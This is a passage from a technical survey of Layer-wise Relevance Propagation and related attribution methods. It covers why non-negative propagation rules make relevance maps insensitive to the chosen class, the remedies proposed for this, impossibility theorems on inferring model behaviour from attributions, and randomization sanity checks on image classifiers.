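
and each layer multiplies the difference between the two units by 2p − 1. This factor is 0.2 in the first example and 3 in the second. The difference keeps its size only if p is 1 or 0, which means that each unit passes all its relevance to a single unit below. In larger layers, some differences can shrink while others grow, but a dense layer has to mix its units, so it is likely to cause one problem or the other.

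The basic rule follows the gradient, so amplification shows up as noise in deep networks. *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (2017) shows that gradients lose their spatial structure as networks get deeper. In an ordinary 50-layer network, they were indistinguishable from white noise. In a 50-layer residual network, which has connections that skip layers, some correlation remained. For residual networks with batch normalisation, a common way of rescaling activations, the paper proves that the correlation falls only with the square root of the depth.

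When inferring a network's general behaviour from many relevance maps, averaging over a dataset can reduce noise, which varies from input to input. But blurring affects every map in the same way, so averaging cannot recover a difference between classes that is missing from all of them.

### Why rules without negative shares converge

Sixt and colleagues proved that the blurring in the first example is typical of the positive rule. Under this rule, each layer has a matrix Z⁺ without negative entries, and the relevance of the inputs is the product of all these matrices and the relevance at the output:

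$$r_0 = Z_1^+ Z_2^+ \cdots Z_n^+\, r_n$$

Their theorem concerns any sequence of non-negative matrices A₁, A₂, … that approaches a limit. The product of all of them converges to a matrix of rank one:

$$\prod_{i=1}^{\infty} A_i = c\,\gamma^{T}$$

Here c and γ are fixed vectors. Multiplying this matrix by any vector v gives c(γᵀv), which is a multiple of c. The class the user selects can therefore change only the size and sign of the whole map. Software usually rescales maps before showing them, which removes differences in size.

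The proof has a geometric interpretation. The columns of the first matrix are arrows with no negative coordinates that together enclose a cone. After multiplication by the second matrix, each new column is a sum of the old columns with non-negative weights, so it lies inside the same cone. The cone gets narrower with each matrix until only one direction is left.

Sixt and colleagues proved this by tracking the cosine of the widest angle between any two columns. This cosine never decreases as layers are added and cannot exceed 1, so it must approach a limit. If that limit were below 1, the cosine would keep growing by at least a fixed factor and eventually pass it, so the limit must be 1. In the two-unit example, the cosine rises from 0.923 after one layer to 0.997 after two and 0.9999 after three.

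The argument fails if the limit of the sequence has a column of zeros or two columns at right angles. When no entries are negative, two columns are at right angles only if no row has a non-zero entry in both, which means the two units pass their relevance to entirely different units below. This is very unlikely in a dense layer, where any two units share thousands of possible inputs. Sixt and colleagues conclude that dense layers meet the theorem's conditions.

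In convolutional layers, how relevance mixes across positions depends on the size of the patches. If each unit receives input from only one position, relevance converges separately at each position, and the map can still vary from place to place. Patches of 3 by 3 positions overlap, so positions mix, but more slowly than in a dense layer. The overlap matters more when the grid is small. The last convolutional layers of ResNet-50, a residual network, have only 7 by 7 positions, and three successive layers with 3-by-3 patches are enough to connect the central position to all 49.

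The theorem does not give the speed of convergence, which matters because real networks have a finite number of layers. Sixt and colleagues simulated the convergence by multiplying random non-negative matrices of the same sizes as the layers of VGG-16, ignoring the spatial structure of the convolutions. The columns of the product converged exponentially and were identical up to rounding error after seven multiplications. Setting half of the entries to zero slowed convergence only slightly.

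### Tests on three image classifiers

Sixt and colleagues tested whether trained networks behave this way. They examined their small classifier, trained on the tiny photographs of CIFAR-10, as well as VGG-16 and ResNet-50, both trained on the large photo collection ImageNet. They used 200 validation images and several methods that, like LRP, replace the gradient with a modified backward pass.

The random-logit test compares the map for the correct class with the map for a randomly chosen class, using structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images. For one group of methods, including the positive rule, the similarity was very close to 1, while the other methods scored between 0.4 and 0.8. For one photograph, applying the positive rule to VGG-16 produced practically the same map for "Persian cat" as for "King Charles spaniel".

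Sixt and colleagues also replaced the trained weights with random ones, starting at the last layer and working down to the first. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that depends on the whole network should change. The methods fell into the same two groups, and in the first group the maps stayed similar even after the randomisation reached the convolutional layers. A random last layer sometimes reversed the sign of the whole map, as the theorem allows, so they also compared the inverted map and reported the higher of the two similarities. Researchers disagree about what such tests can prove, as discussed in the section on controlled tests.

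The third test measured the convergence directly. Sixt and colleagues replaced the relevance at an upper layer with random numbers, passed them down through the lower layers, and repeated this with a second random set. If the two results point in the same direction, the cosine of the angle between them is 1, and the lower layers have erased the difference between the starting sets. The test used five random vectors for each image and covered 1,000 backward paths.

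| Method | Result of the cosine test |
|---|---|
| Basic rule | No convergence |
| DeepLIFT | No convergence |
| Positive rule | Among the fastest to converge |
| Alpha-beta rule (α = 2, β = 1) | Convergence |
| Alpha-beta rule (α = 5, β = 4) | Weaker convergence on VGG-16, considerable on ResNet-50 |
| PatternAttribution | Slower convergence, but still exponential |
| Guided Backprop, Deconv, RectGrad | Convergence |

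All methods except the basic rule and DeepLIFT reached a cosine of at least 0.99. Even in the small six-layer network, the median cosine under the positive rule was above 0.999999.

DeepLIFT is closely related to the methods that failed. It compares each activation with its value for a reference input, such as a blurred version of the image, and tracks positive and negative relevance separately. However, a negative weight turns negative relevance in one layer into positive relevance in the layer below, so the two influence each other. When Sixt and colleagues removed only this interaction, DeepLIFT converged too. This result supports their explanation better than a comparison of unrelated methods could.

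A method that does not converge can still produce maps that are hard to read. Kohlbrenner and colleagues examined VGG-16's relevance maps for a picture of a cat and a dog. When they used the basic rule in every layer, the maps for "tiger cat" and "Bernese mountain dog" were complex and noisy, and highlighted much the same areas. The basic rule can thus produce maps that differ numerically but do not help a person see why the network distinguishes the two animals.

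Few people had noticed that so many methods ignore the class. Sixt and colleagues suggest that users tend to blame the network for an implausible map because they don't know what the right one would look like. The standard datasets also mostly show one object per image, so a map that highlights any prominent object looks correct. Such maps may be good enough for some applications. Sixt and colleagues mention brain scans of patients with Alzheimer's disease, where local features predict the disease and the image contains little conflicting evidence.

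### Using different rules in dense layers

The most common remedy is a composite rule, which applies the basic or epsilon rule in the dense layers and the alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers. *Discovering Transferable Forensic Features for CNN-generated Images Detection* (2022), for example, combines the epsilon and positive rules in this way. A composite rule avoids repeated blurring in the dense layers and repeated amplification in the many convolutional layers below them.

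Kohlbrenner and colleagues were the first to measure the benefit. They reasoned that if a network recognises an object by looking at the object itself, most positive relevance should fall within the object's bounding box. They divided the share of positive relevance inside the box by the box's share of the image area, so that a uniform map scores 1. The tests covered about 10,000 images from the Pascal VOC dataset with the classifier CaffeNet, and 50,000 images from ImageNet with VGG-16:

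| Rule | CaffeNet | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Best composite rule | 2.72 | 1.90 |
| Basic rule in every layer | 2.13 | 1.35 |
| Positive rule in every layer | 1.49 | 1.61 |
| Uniform map | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The composite rule was best in both cases, but the basic rule did worse than the positive rule on VGG-16 and better on CaffeNet. Kohlbrenner and colleagues attribute the basic rule's poor result on VGG-16 to that network's greater depth, which makes gradients noisier. The positive rule did worse on CaffeNet because many Pascal VOC images contain objects of several classes, and the rule tends to highlight all of them. Each ImageNet picture had a single class label, so ignoring the class did little harm there.

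The measure also assumes that the networks used the objects. Kohlbrenner and colleagues checked this by covering either the object or the background with an average colour. Covering the object lowered the class score more than covering the background, so the assumption is reasonable on average. However, a bounding box can only show whether relevance is in roughly the right region, not whether the details highlighted inside the box were the ones that mattered.

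Sixt and colleagues found that randomising the weights of VGG-16 changed composite maps mainly in how bright each region was. The relevance vectors stayed distinct through the dense layers and began to converge as soon as the alpha-beta rule was applied in the convolutional layers. The dense layers could therefore determine which region stood out, but had little influence on which details stood out within it.

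On ResNet-50, the composite rule did not even solve the regional problem. This network has only one dense layer, so changing the rule can improve little. The network averages over all positions before the dense layer, and in the backward pass every position in the last convolutional layer receives the same vector. The positions then mix quickly because the grid is only 7 by 7.

This limits what we can learn from a composite map about a network's general strategy. If the map for "cat" highlights the animal's outline, that doesn't show that the network recognises cats by their shape, because the outline might stand out whichever class the user had chosen. Sixt and colleagues point to an experiment by Robert Geirhos and others in which networks classified a cat-shaped figure with elephant texture as an elephant. Many modified backward methods nevertheless tend to highlight contours.

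### Subtracting the map of another class

Gu and colleagues had noticed the lack of class information two years before the theorem. They used the positive rule in all layers but the first to compute maps for the three most probable classes in AlexNet, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, and another map for ten randomly chosen classes together. The maps for each image were almost identical. A picture of a zebra and an elephant gave the same map for both animals.

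Their solution, contrastive LRP, is to compute a second map for everything except the chosen class and subtract it from the first:

$$R_{\text{contrastive}} = \max(0,\; R - R_{\text{other}})$$

The second map was made by either distributing the same score evenly over all other classes or reversing the signs of the weights leading to the chosen class. Most of the relevance the two maps shared cancelled out, and the map for "zebra" then highlighted only the zebra.

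The contrastive maps for the eight dense units in the toyshop picture differed clearly. Three units now had maps centred on the lion, the gorilla and the monkey, and two others both had maps centred on the tiger. Gu and colleagues checked this by covering a small patch at the highest point of each map and recording how all eight activations changed. Covering a unit's own patch often lowered its activation more than covering any of the other patches. This test is useful evidence because it changes the input, but it involved only a few units and there was no established measure for comparing them.

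The results for whole classes are less convincing. When Gu and colleagues covered a 9-by-9-pixel patch at the highest point of each map for VGG-16, the activation for the correct class fell by 0.371 with ordinary LRP and by 0.384 and 0.391 with the two contrastive versions. Covering a random patch lowered it by 0.081. But the largest drop, 0.448, came from Guided Backprop, which later tests by Sixt and colleagues found to be insensitive to class. A method's score on this measure evidently depends more on finding an important patch than on distinguishing between classes.

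Subtracting the maps helps in the two-unit network, but becomes fragile as layers are added. After three layers, the maps were (0.504, 0.496) and (0.496, 0.504). Subtracting the second from the first and removing the negative part leaves (0.008, 0), which looks like a clear result after rescaling. After seven layers, the difference would be only about one part in 80,000, and small errors could easily outweigh it. Sixt and colleagues therefore judge that contrastive LRP does not resolve the underlying convergence. They say the same about a related method that introduces negative shares only in the final dense layer, because adding more dense layers would make its maps insensitive to the class again.

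The two groups also disagree about the cause. Gu and colleagues blamed the pattern of active units and the pooling layers, which pass on only the largest activation in each small area. These determine which units can receive relevance, and they are the same for every class. Sixt and colleagues reject this explanation because the basic rule uses the same active units and pooling choices, yet did not converge. Gu and colleagues' explanation may still account for the similar areas in the noisy maps that Kohlbrenner and colleagues saw, but it can't explain why the positive rule does so much worse in the random-logit test.

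### Keeping negative relevance

The theorem applies only to matrices without negative entries, so an obvious response is to let more negative relevance through. The usual setting of the alpha-beta rule, α = 2 and β = 1, was too weak for this. Raising the values to 5 and 4 reduced the convergence on VGG-16 but made the maps noisier, much as we would expect from the two-unit example. Sixt and colleagues think DeepLIFT's way of passing back negative relevance is more promising.

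Nyiri and Gibaru propose a version of LRP that avoids dividing by small numbers, except at skip connections. In exchange, it conserves relevance only up to a constant factor. Their version addresses one source of amplification, but it does not guarantee that maps for different classes remain distinct.

The theorem applies less to language. Arras and colleagues used the basic rule for their film-review maps, and AttnLRP uses the epsilon rule in the linear layers of language models. Both rules allow negative shares. The dense layers in an MLP block also cannot spread relevance from one word to another, because the block handles each token position separately. The units inside the block are still hard to interpret. Sixt and colleagues did not test any transformers, but they expect rules with only positive shares to converge in recurrent networks as well.

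### Maps as information instead of scores

Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, propose that people have misread these maps. In their view, a map from the positive rule or a similar method shows what input information the network used for its decision, not how much each pixel contributed to it. They also cover Guided Backprop and RectGrad, which do not fit the theorem about non-negative matrices, but the only LRP rule they consider is the positive rule.

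Their central quantity is the alignment between a map R and an image x, which is again the cosine of an angle:

$$\alpha(R,x)=\frac{\langle R,x\rangle}{\lVert R\rVert\,\lVert x\rVert}$$

In a network with one hidden layer and random weights, a hidden unit is active only if its weight vector has a positive dot product with the image. If the backward pass keeps only positive relevance, the map is a weighted sum of the active units' weight vectors. When there are many units and their weight vectors are spread evenly over all directions, the components that don't point along the image cancel out. Zheng and colleagues prove that the map is then approximately the image. With the ordinary gradient, some active units enter the sum with a negative sign, so the image appears less clearly in the map.

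A second theorem extends this to deeper networks. It shows that if the relevance arriving at a hidden layer already resembles that layer's activations, the relevance one layer down will be closer to the image than if the arriving relevance had been random. The proof assumes that the units' weight vectors are equally long and at right angles. Random weights in large layers nearly satisfy this condition, but the trained weights of VGG-16 fit it less well. In tests on ImageNet images, alignment increased as more layers used a rule of this kind, and was higher with random weights than with trained ones.

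On this account, randomising weights changes the maps so little because random weights still reproduce the image. To test their explanation against that of Sixt and colleagues, Zheng and colleagues removed weights instead of randomising them. They kept only 0.25% of the inputs to a dense layer, and only the first row and column of each convolutional filter. The maps lost much of their content. They argue that if rank-one convergence were the whole explanation, the maps should have survived any change to the upper layers.

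The test shows that the kind of change matters, but it is not decisive evidence against the theorem. Removing nearly all weights can leave units with no positive inputs, or with none in common, and the theorem excludes these cases. Sixt and colleagues also found that convolutional layers converge more slowly across positions, so upper layers can still affect which regions stand out. The two accounts may well be compatible, because convergence explains why all classes have nearly the same map and alignment explains why that map looks like the image.

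Zheng and colleagues also offer new uses for the maps. When a network mistook a loupe for a tub, they started the backward pass from the activations of successively higher layers. Across the resulting maps, colour and background faded while a drain and a human figure became more prominent. In another experiment, they fed maps back into a network as images. The network's original classifications were more often correct when it responded similarly to the map and the image. However, they computed these maps with Guided Backprop, so the result may not carry over to LRP.

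Their reading fits the evidence better than treating positive-rule maps as class-specific scores, but it is also a much weaker claim. A random network has learned nothing about cats or tubs, yet its map still closely resembles the image, so "used" can mean little more than that active units passed the information on. If the background is missing from a trained network's map, one might predict that changing the background will not affect the output, and test this on new images. But a drain's presence in the map doesn't show whether it counted for "tub", against it, or equally for every class.

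## Theoretical limits on inferring behaviour from attributions

Better propagation rules can reduce blurring and noise, but even a perfectly computed map may lack the information a reader wants. Several mathematical results concern this problem, but most are about other attribution methods, so it takes work to establish whether they apply to LRP.

### A hypothesis test about one feature

Suppose a user has attributions for a loan application and wants to know whether raising one feature, such as income, would raise or lower the model's score. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) treats this as a hypothesis test. The null and alternative hypotheses specify different curves for the model's output as the feature varies within a distance δ of its current value. The user decides whether to reject the null hypothesis using only the attributions.

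Specificity is the probability of keeping the null hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the alternative is true. Each is calculated for the worst-case model among those the user considers possible. Deciding by coin toss gives 0.5 for both.

The theorem concerns methods that are complete and linear. A complete method satisfies

$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu} f(X)$$

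where φ_j is the attribution of feature j and μ is a baseline, such as the training data or a single black image. A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function, value and baseline. Two popular methods meet both conditions: SHAP, which averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features, and Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a line from the baseline to the input. For any such method and any test based on its attributions,

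$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

so the user cannot be sure of doing better than with the coin.

The proof assumes that the baseline includes values of the feature outside the range of interest, and that the class of models contains functions that follow the chosen curve within that range and are piecewise linear outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size satisfy the second assumption.

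Suppose a model has one feature, whose current value is 0, and a user asks about the model's behaviour between −1 and 1. If the baseline is a single reference input at 3, completeness fixes the attribution at f(0) − f(3). One model could rise with slope 1 through the range and then drop to −5 at the reference input, while another falls with slope 1 through the range and continues down to −5 at the same input. Both output 0 at the current value, so both have an attribution of 5, and no test based on the attribution alone can tell them apart. In the general proof, Bilodeau and colleagues choose the slope outside the range to produce any attribution they like, and use linearity to extend this to many features.

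We can infer little about typical models from a worst-case theorem, so the paper also examines average cases. For the functions axⁿ − x, where the coefficient a is drawn from a normal distribution, the attribution had the wrong sign more than a quarter of the time, given a mild condition on the baseline. In the paper's experiments, ten networks were trained on each of eight datasets, and attributions were compared with the actual effect of changing a feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost all cases. Plain gradients sometimes did much better on the five tabular datasets, but every method was near chance on the three image datasets. The image result is weak evidence about relevance maps because the experiments did not include LRP and treated each pixel as a separate feature, whereas few people use a heatmap to predict the effect of changing one pixel.

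### Whether the theorem covers LRP

LRP has no baseline. Its conservation property makes the relevances add up to f(x), which Sarpong and Commey count as completeness, but this matches the definition above only if the average output over the baseline is zero. According to *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025), simply dropping the baseline leads to a contradiction. If a model always outputs the same nonzero number c, no feature affects the output, so every attribution should be zero, yet the attributions also have to add up to c. In a ReLU network, such a constant has to come from the biases, so how LRP treats the biases determines which requirement it violates.

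The propagation rules differ on both conditions. The entries on totals partly follow *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework*:

| Rule | Total relevance of the inputs | Linear |
|---|---|---|
| Basic, with biases in the denominator | f(x) minus the biases' share | Yes, in ReLU networks |
| Basic, without biases in the denominator | f(x) | Not in general |
| Epsilon | Varies with the input | Not in general |
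| Gamma, positive, and alpha-beta with α − β = 1 | f(x) | Not in general |
| Alpha-beta with other values | A fixed multiple of f(x) | Not in general |

The linearity condition assumes that attributions depend only on the function a network computes. Most of the rules fail this condition because their attributions also depend on how the network computes that function.

The basic rule meets both conditions in ReLU networks without biases if the baseline is an input of zeros. But doubling all the inputs of such a network always doubles its output, so this class of models lacks many of the curves that the proof requires, and the theorem as stated does not cover LRP.

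The underlying problem still affects LRP. The networks f = x and f = ReLU(2 − x) both output 1 at x = 1. If the denominator leaves out the bias, the basic rule assigns x a relevance of 1 in both, because a single input receives all the relevance. Yet raising x raises the first output and lowers the second. In a network that adds up many such one-input parts, each input's relevance equals the output of its own part, which doesn't show whether that output rises or falls as the input increases. For these networks, using relevance to test for that direction is also no better than random guessing.

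Including the bias in the denominator solves this particular problem. The map of ReLU(2 − x) then has −1 for the input and 2 for the bias, and the minus sign correctly indicates that raising x lowers the output. This version of the basic rule equals gradient times input, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient is reliable for answering questions about sufficiently small changes. Conservation among the inputs is a poor reason to trust a map's predictions about changes, since the version without it predicts better here.

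### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues advise users to state exactly what they want to know and then test it by running the model many times. To find out whether the output depends on a certain feature, for instance, they sample n values of the feature at random and check whether any of them moves the output beyond a threshold ε. If the output can change by at most L per unit of the feature, this test never raises a false alarm, and its sensitivity is

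$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five evaluations are enough for a sensitivity of 92%. The number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. For a ten-pixel watermark, a sensitivity above 90% requires roughly 20,000 evaluations.

Relevance maps take much less computation than testing features directly, so it makes sense to use them to choose a few features to test. The risk is that a feature the map misses never gets tested.

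### Collecting more maps

In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) examine whether many maps together reveal what a single map cannot, by asking which functions an explanation rules out. They start with all the functions the user considers possible and keep those that match the observed output. An explanation is informative if it narrows down how the remaining functions can behave on a random sample of other inputs. This is a weak requirement, because ruling out some behaviour in a tiny neighbourhood is enough.

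Gradients fail even this test if the function could be any differentiable function, since it could have the observed gradient at one point and behave differently an arbitrarily short distance away. Limiting how steep the function can be does not help, but gradients become informative if how fast the slope can change is also limited. Günther and colleagues prove that their negative results still hold for any finite number of explanations.

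They did not analyse LRP, but a similar argument works for the basic, epsilon, gamma and alpha-beta rules. Take any ReLU network and a finite set of inputs whose maps someone has examined. Then choose another input x* and add the hidden unit

$$h(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(r - \sum_i |x_i - x^*_i|\Big)$$

which a ReLU network can compute because |u| = ReLU(u) + ReLU(−u). If r is small enough, the unit is inactive for all the examined inputs. It then contributes nothing and receives no relevance, so every map stays exactly the same. Near x*, however, the unit can change the output by any amount, depending on the weight that connects it to the output.

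No finite collection of maps can exclude such a unit, although someone who inspects the weights might find it, and training may rarely produce one. Günther and colleagues consider only conclusions that are certain, not those that many explanations make probable, and their proofs concern tabular data. They suggest supplying explanations together with further information, such as how stable the gradient is around the input.

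Averaging attributions over a dataset can also hide a feature's influence. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (2025) describes how practitioners often average the absolute SHAP values of each feature and discard features with small averages. This is safe only if the discarded feature has no influence on the outputs across the data. With LRP, a feature can have such influence even if its average relevance is exactly zero. Suppose the network computes ReLU(x₂ − x₁), where x₂ is always 1 and x₁ is either 0 or 1. When x₁ is 0, it contributes nothing, so x₂ receives all the relevance. When x₁ is 1, the output is 0, so neither input receives relevance. The average relevance of x₁ is therefore zero, although x₁ alone determines the output. Using the z^B rule for the first layer avoids the problem in this example, because it gives each input half of the relevance when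 x₁ is 0.

### Two networks that compute the same function

For non-negative inputs, the following networks always have the same output:

$$f_{\text{direct}} = x_1 \qquad f_{\text{cancelling}} = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$$

At (1, 1), the hidden units of the cancelling network have activations of 2 and 1, and the output is 1. The positive rule ignores the subtracted unit and passes all the relevance to the other one, which divides it equally between its inputs. So x₂ receives half of the relevance even though it never affects the output. The basic rule assigns the hidden units 2 and −1, and the shares of x₂ cancel:

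| Rule | Direct network | Cancelling network |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Gamma (γ = 1) | (1, 0) | (0.67, 0.33) |
| Positive | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) |

Multiplying x₂ by 99 in both hidden units makes the distortion much worse. The function is still x₁, but the positive rule now assigns x₁ only 1% of the relevance.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) argues that attributions should be identical for any two networks with identical outputs, a requirement called implementation invariance. Gradients meet this requirement because the intermediate steps cancel out under the chain rule. LRP replaces gradients with ratios that do not generally obey the chain rule. LRP's basic rule in ReLU networks is an exception, since it is equivalent to gradient times input when it accounts for the biases.

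The same thing can happen in an image classifier. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) uses a setting in which some image regions have no connection to the output being explained. Inserting an extra linear layer adds contributions from these regions, which cancel in the next layer. The modified network computes the same function, but the positive rule now assigns nearly all the relevance to the disconnected regions.

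A defender of LRP could reply that the two small networks work differently. The cancelling network processes x₂ and then removes its effect, and deleting the hidden unit ReLU(x₂) would change the output at (1, 1) from 1 to 2. An account of the network's mechanism should include this cancellation, which a method that depended only on the input-output function could not reveal.

This is a good argument for examining relevance in hidden layers, but not for using the positive rule. The basic rule reveals the cancellation by assigning the hidden units relevances of 2 and −1, whereas the positive rule assigns them 1 and 0, which hides the unit that does the cancelling. The positive rule's input map also suggests that x₂ supports the output, although removing x₂ doesn't lower it. Dependence on the implementation is therefore a fault when predicting behaviour, but it can be useful for describing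 a mechanism if the rule keeps negative contributions visible.

When two features are strongly correlated, one network may rely mostly on the first, while another that is about equally accurate relies mostly on the second. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that, in such cases, no ranking of features can at once be faithful to each network, stay the same across networks and order every pair of features. LRP explains one trained network, so its results don't need to be the same across networks, but they may not hold for the next network trained on the same data.

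### What Deep Taylor decomposition leaves undetermined

Deep Taylor decomposition derives several LRP rules from Taylor expansions around reference points, or roots. *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2015), which introduced the method, describes the root as the free variable of the decomposition and a good root as one that removes the object from the image. This still leaves a choice of root. The earlier AND unit, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), outputs 1 at the input (1, 1). Its possible roots include (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5), which give relevances of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) respectively. Each pair of relevances sums to the output.

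Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, analyse what happens when such expansions follow one another through a network. In a ReLU network, each root has to lie in the same linear region as the actual input, because the gradient can be quite different elsewhere. They prove that working layer by layer does not enlarge this region. If the roots also stay constant under small changes of the input, the result is

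$$R(x) = R(\tilde x) + \nabla f(x) \odot (x - \tilde x)$$

where x̃ is the root and ⊙ multiplies the entries one by one. With a root of zero and no relevance at the root, this is gradient times input, the noisy method that Deep Taylor decomposition was supposed to improve on.

If the roots move with the input, the formula gains a term that depends on how they move. The theory does not restrict this term, so Sixt and Landgraf conclude that a suitable choice of roots can justify any explanation.

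Sixt and Landgraf also point out that the method's assumption of a constant ratio between relevance and activation could hold at best within one linear region, and that the method does not ensure the roots stay in that region. They checked 1,000 inputs of a small three-layer network with random weights. Under the gamma rule with γ = 1, only 38.7% of the roots had the same gradient as the input, although the theory requires all of them to. All the other rules they tested also fell short. Because the network was untrained, the figure is a counterexample to the theory and not an estimate for real classifiers. Deeper networks can have exponentially more linear regions, which makes it harder to keep roots in the right one.

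Smooth activation functions would remove the linear regions, but each further layer would then add a higher-order derivative to the calculation. Sixt and Landgraf also contrast Deep Taylor decomposition with Shapley values, which are the only solution to a set of four axioms. No comparable result existed for Deep Taylor decomposition.

*Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* (2026) starts from a reference, a set of numbers for the network's connections taken from the forward pass. It proves that exactly one admissible way of dividing relevance has zero relative entropy to the reference, meaning it keeps the reference's proportions. Three classical LRP rules correspond to three ways of weighting positive and negative contributions in the reference. This makes the rules clearer, but someone still has to choose the reference, and the theorem does not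 determine which choice best predicts behaviour. The criticism of Deep Taylor decomposition removes a theoretical reason for trusting the maps but doesn't show that they are useless, so the case for any particular rule has to rest on tests.

### When a global explanation is easier to compute

It seems natural that explaining one decision should be easier than explaining a whole model. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, show that this depends on the type of model. They study models with binary inputs and outputs. A set of features is a local sufficient reason if fixing those features at their present values guarantees the present output, whatever values the others take. It is a global sufficient reason if this works for every input. The task is to determine whether such a set exists with at most k features:

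| Model | Local reason | Global reason |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Decision tree | NP-complete | Polynomial time |
| Neural network | Σ₂ᴾ-complete | coNP-complete |

Problems solvable in polynomial time have efficient algorithms. Computer scientists widely believe that NP-complete and coNP-complete problems do not, and that Σ₂ᴾ-complete problems are harder still.

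The global task is easier for trees and networks because each has only one minimal global reason, while a single decision can have exponentially many minimal local reasons. A program can find the global reason by removing features one at a time and checking whether the rest still suffice. The order of removal doesn't matter, so a network with n features needs only about n checks by verification software, although each check can be very slow.

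The global task is sometimes harder than the local one and sometimes equally hard. A feature is necessary for a decision if changing it alone can change the output, which takes one extra run of the network to check. Checking whether a feature is necessary for every input is coNP-complete. Counting how many ways of filling in the other features preserve the output is equally hard locally and globally.

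*Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) proves that certain global explanations with guarantees can be computed efficiently even for neural networks, while computing the corresponding local explanations is NP-hard even in very simple settings.

These results do not mean that a general account of a network is easy to obtain. The minimal global reason consists of exactly the features that can affect the output for some input. For both AND and OR, it contains both input variables, so it does not distinguish the two functions. For an image classifier, it could well include almost every pixel. LRP takes only one backward pass, so under standard complexity assumptions it cannot find smallest sufficient reasons for networks in general. High relevance therefore does not guarantee that the highlighted features are enough to produce the output.

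### Room for other kinds of evidence

None of these theorems rules out drawing statistical conclusions about a network from many examples. Someone might use relevance maps to form a rule for when a classifier labels an image "cat", then test the rule on 300 new images drawn at random. If the rule predicts the classifier's output correctly every time, its error rate on such images is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. This bound holds whatever the network's internal structure, but it does not extend to other kinds of images.

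Another option is to use the relevance of hidden units. The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues concerns attributions to a function's inputs. As the example of the cancelling network showed, hidden relevance can contain information that no input map has, but the propagation rule can also hide that information.

Interventions show what the network does after a change, which maps do not. In *Matryoshka attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) use interventions to learn scores for a language model's internal parts. At each training step, their method draws a random number k and largely preserves the k parts with the highest scores. It moves the activations of the other parts towards their values from another input, then adjusts the scores to keep the original behaviour. They argue that the impossibility theorem does not apply because only the order of the scores matters, so the scores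 need not sum to a particular total. The user also chooses the task that the method optimises, as Bilodeau and colleagues had recommended. The scores still depend on the inputs and replacement values used in training, and only further tests can show whether they hold for others.

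## Controlled tests of whether the maps are right

The correct relevance map for a trained network is unknown, so researchers have to test maps indirectly. They have scrambled a network's weights to see whether its maps change, deleted parts of the input to see whether the output changes, and built tasks for which they know which part of the input matters. LRP has done well in some of these tests and badly in others, partly because the tests measure different properties of a map.

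### Scrambling the network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed that the heatmaps of some explanation methods can closely resemble the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that marks sharp changes of brightness in an image and involves no trained network. They proposed two tests to expose such methods. In the model randomization test, which Sixt and colleagues later ran as well, they replaced the weights of the image classifier Inception v3 with random values in 17 stages. In the data randomization test, they trained networks on images with shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the labels. If a map reflects what a network has learned, both procedures should change it a great deal.

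Plain gradients changed substantially when the weights were randomized, but Guided Backprop, which discards negative values during the backward pass, hardly changed. Adebayo and colleagues did not test LRP by name, but they included gradient times input, which equals LRP's basic rule in ReLU networks without biases. Its result depended on how they compared the maps. The outline of a bird stayed visible after they randomized several blocks of layers, and the ranking of pixels by absolute relevance stayed similar. When they took the signs into account, the rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they randomized the top layers.

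For example, if four pixels have values 0, 1, 1 and 0, and the trained network's gradients are 3, 2, −1 and 4, the map is (0, 2, −1, 0). If scrambling changes the gradients to −2, −1, 3 and 1, the map becomes (0, −1, 3, 0). The same two pixels stand out in both maps, because a black pixel gets zero relevance whatever the weights are, but both signs have reversed. Someone who looks only at which pixels stand out would not notice that evidence for the class had become evidence against it.

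Later studies tested LRP itself. In *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019), LRP maps of VGG-16 still showed a bird's structure after the weights in several blocks were randomized, while a variant in which the classes compete for each pixel removed much of that structure. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) tests SplitLRP, which applies the epsilon rule to a network rewritten as the difference of two simpler functions. When the weights in the last three feed-forward layers of VGG-16 were randomized, the rank correlation between the old and new maps was about 1.00, but their structural similarity was only 0.45 to 0.56. Whether the maps appear to depend on these layers therefore varies with the measure used.

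### The reply from LRP's developers

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), who include several of LRP's developers, argue in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that a map can score badly in the randomization test and still be right. They found that LRP and Guided Backprop did worse than gradient methods when the network was randomized, but clearly better when the image was altered. For the image test, they blurred the 30 highest-scoring regions in each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, one region at a time.

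Part of the discrepancy comes from structural similarity, the usual measure for comparing maps. For each small patch it contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C_2}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C_2}$$

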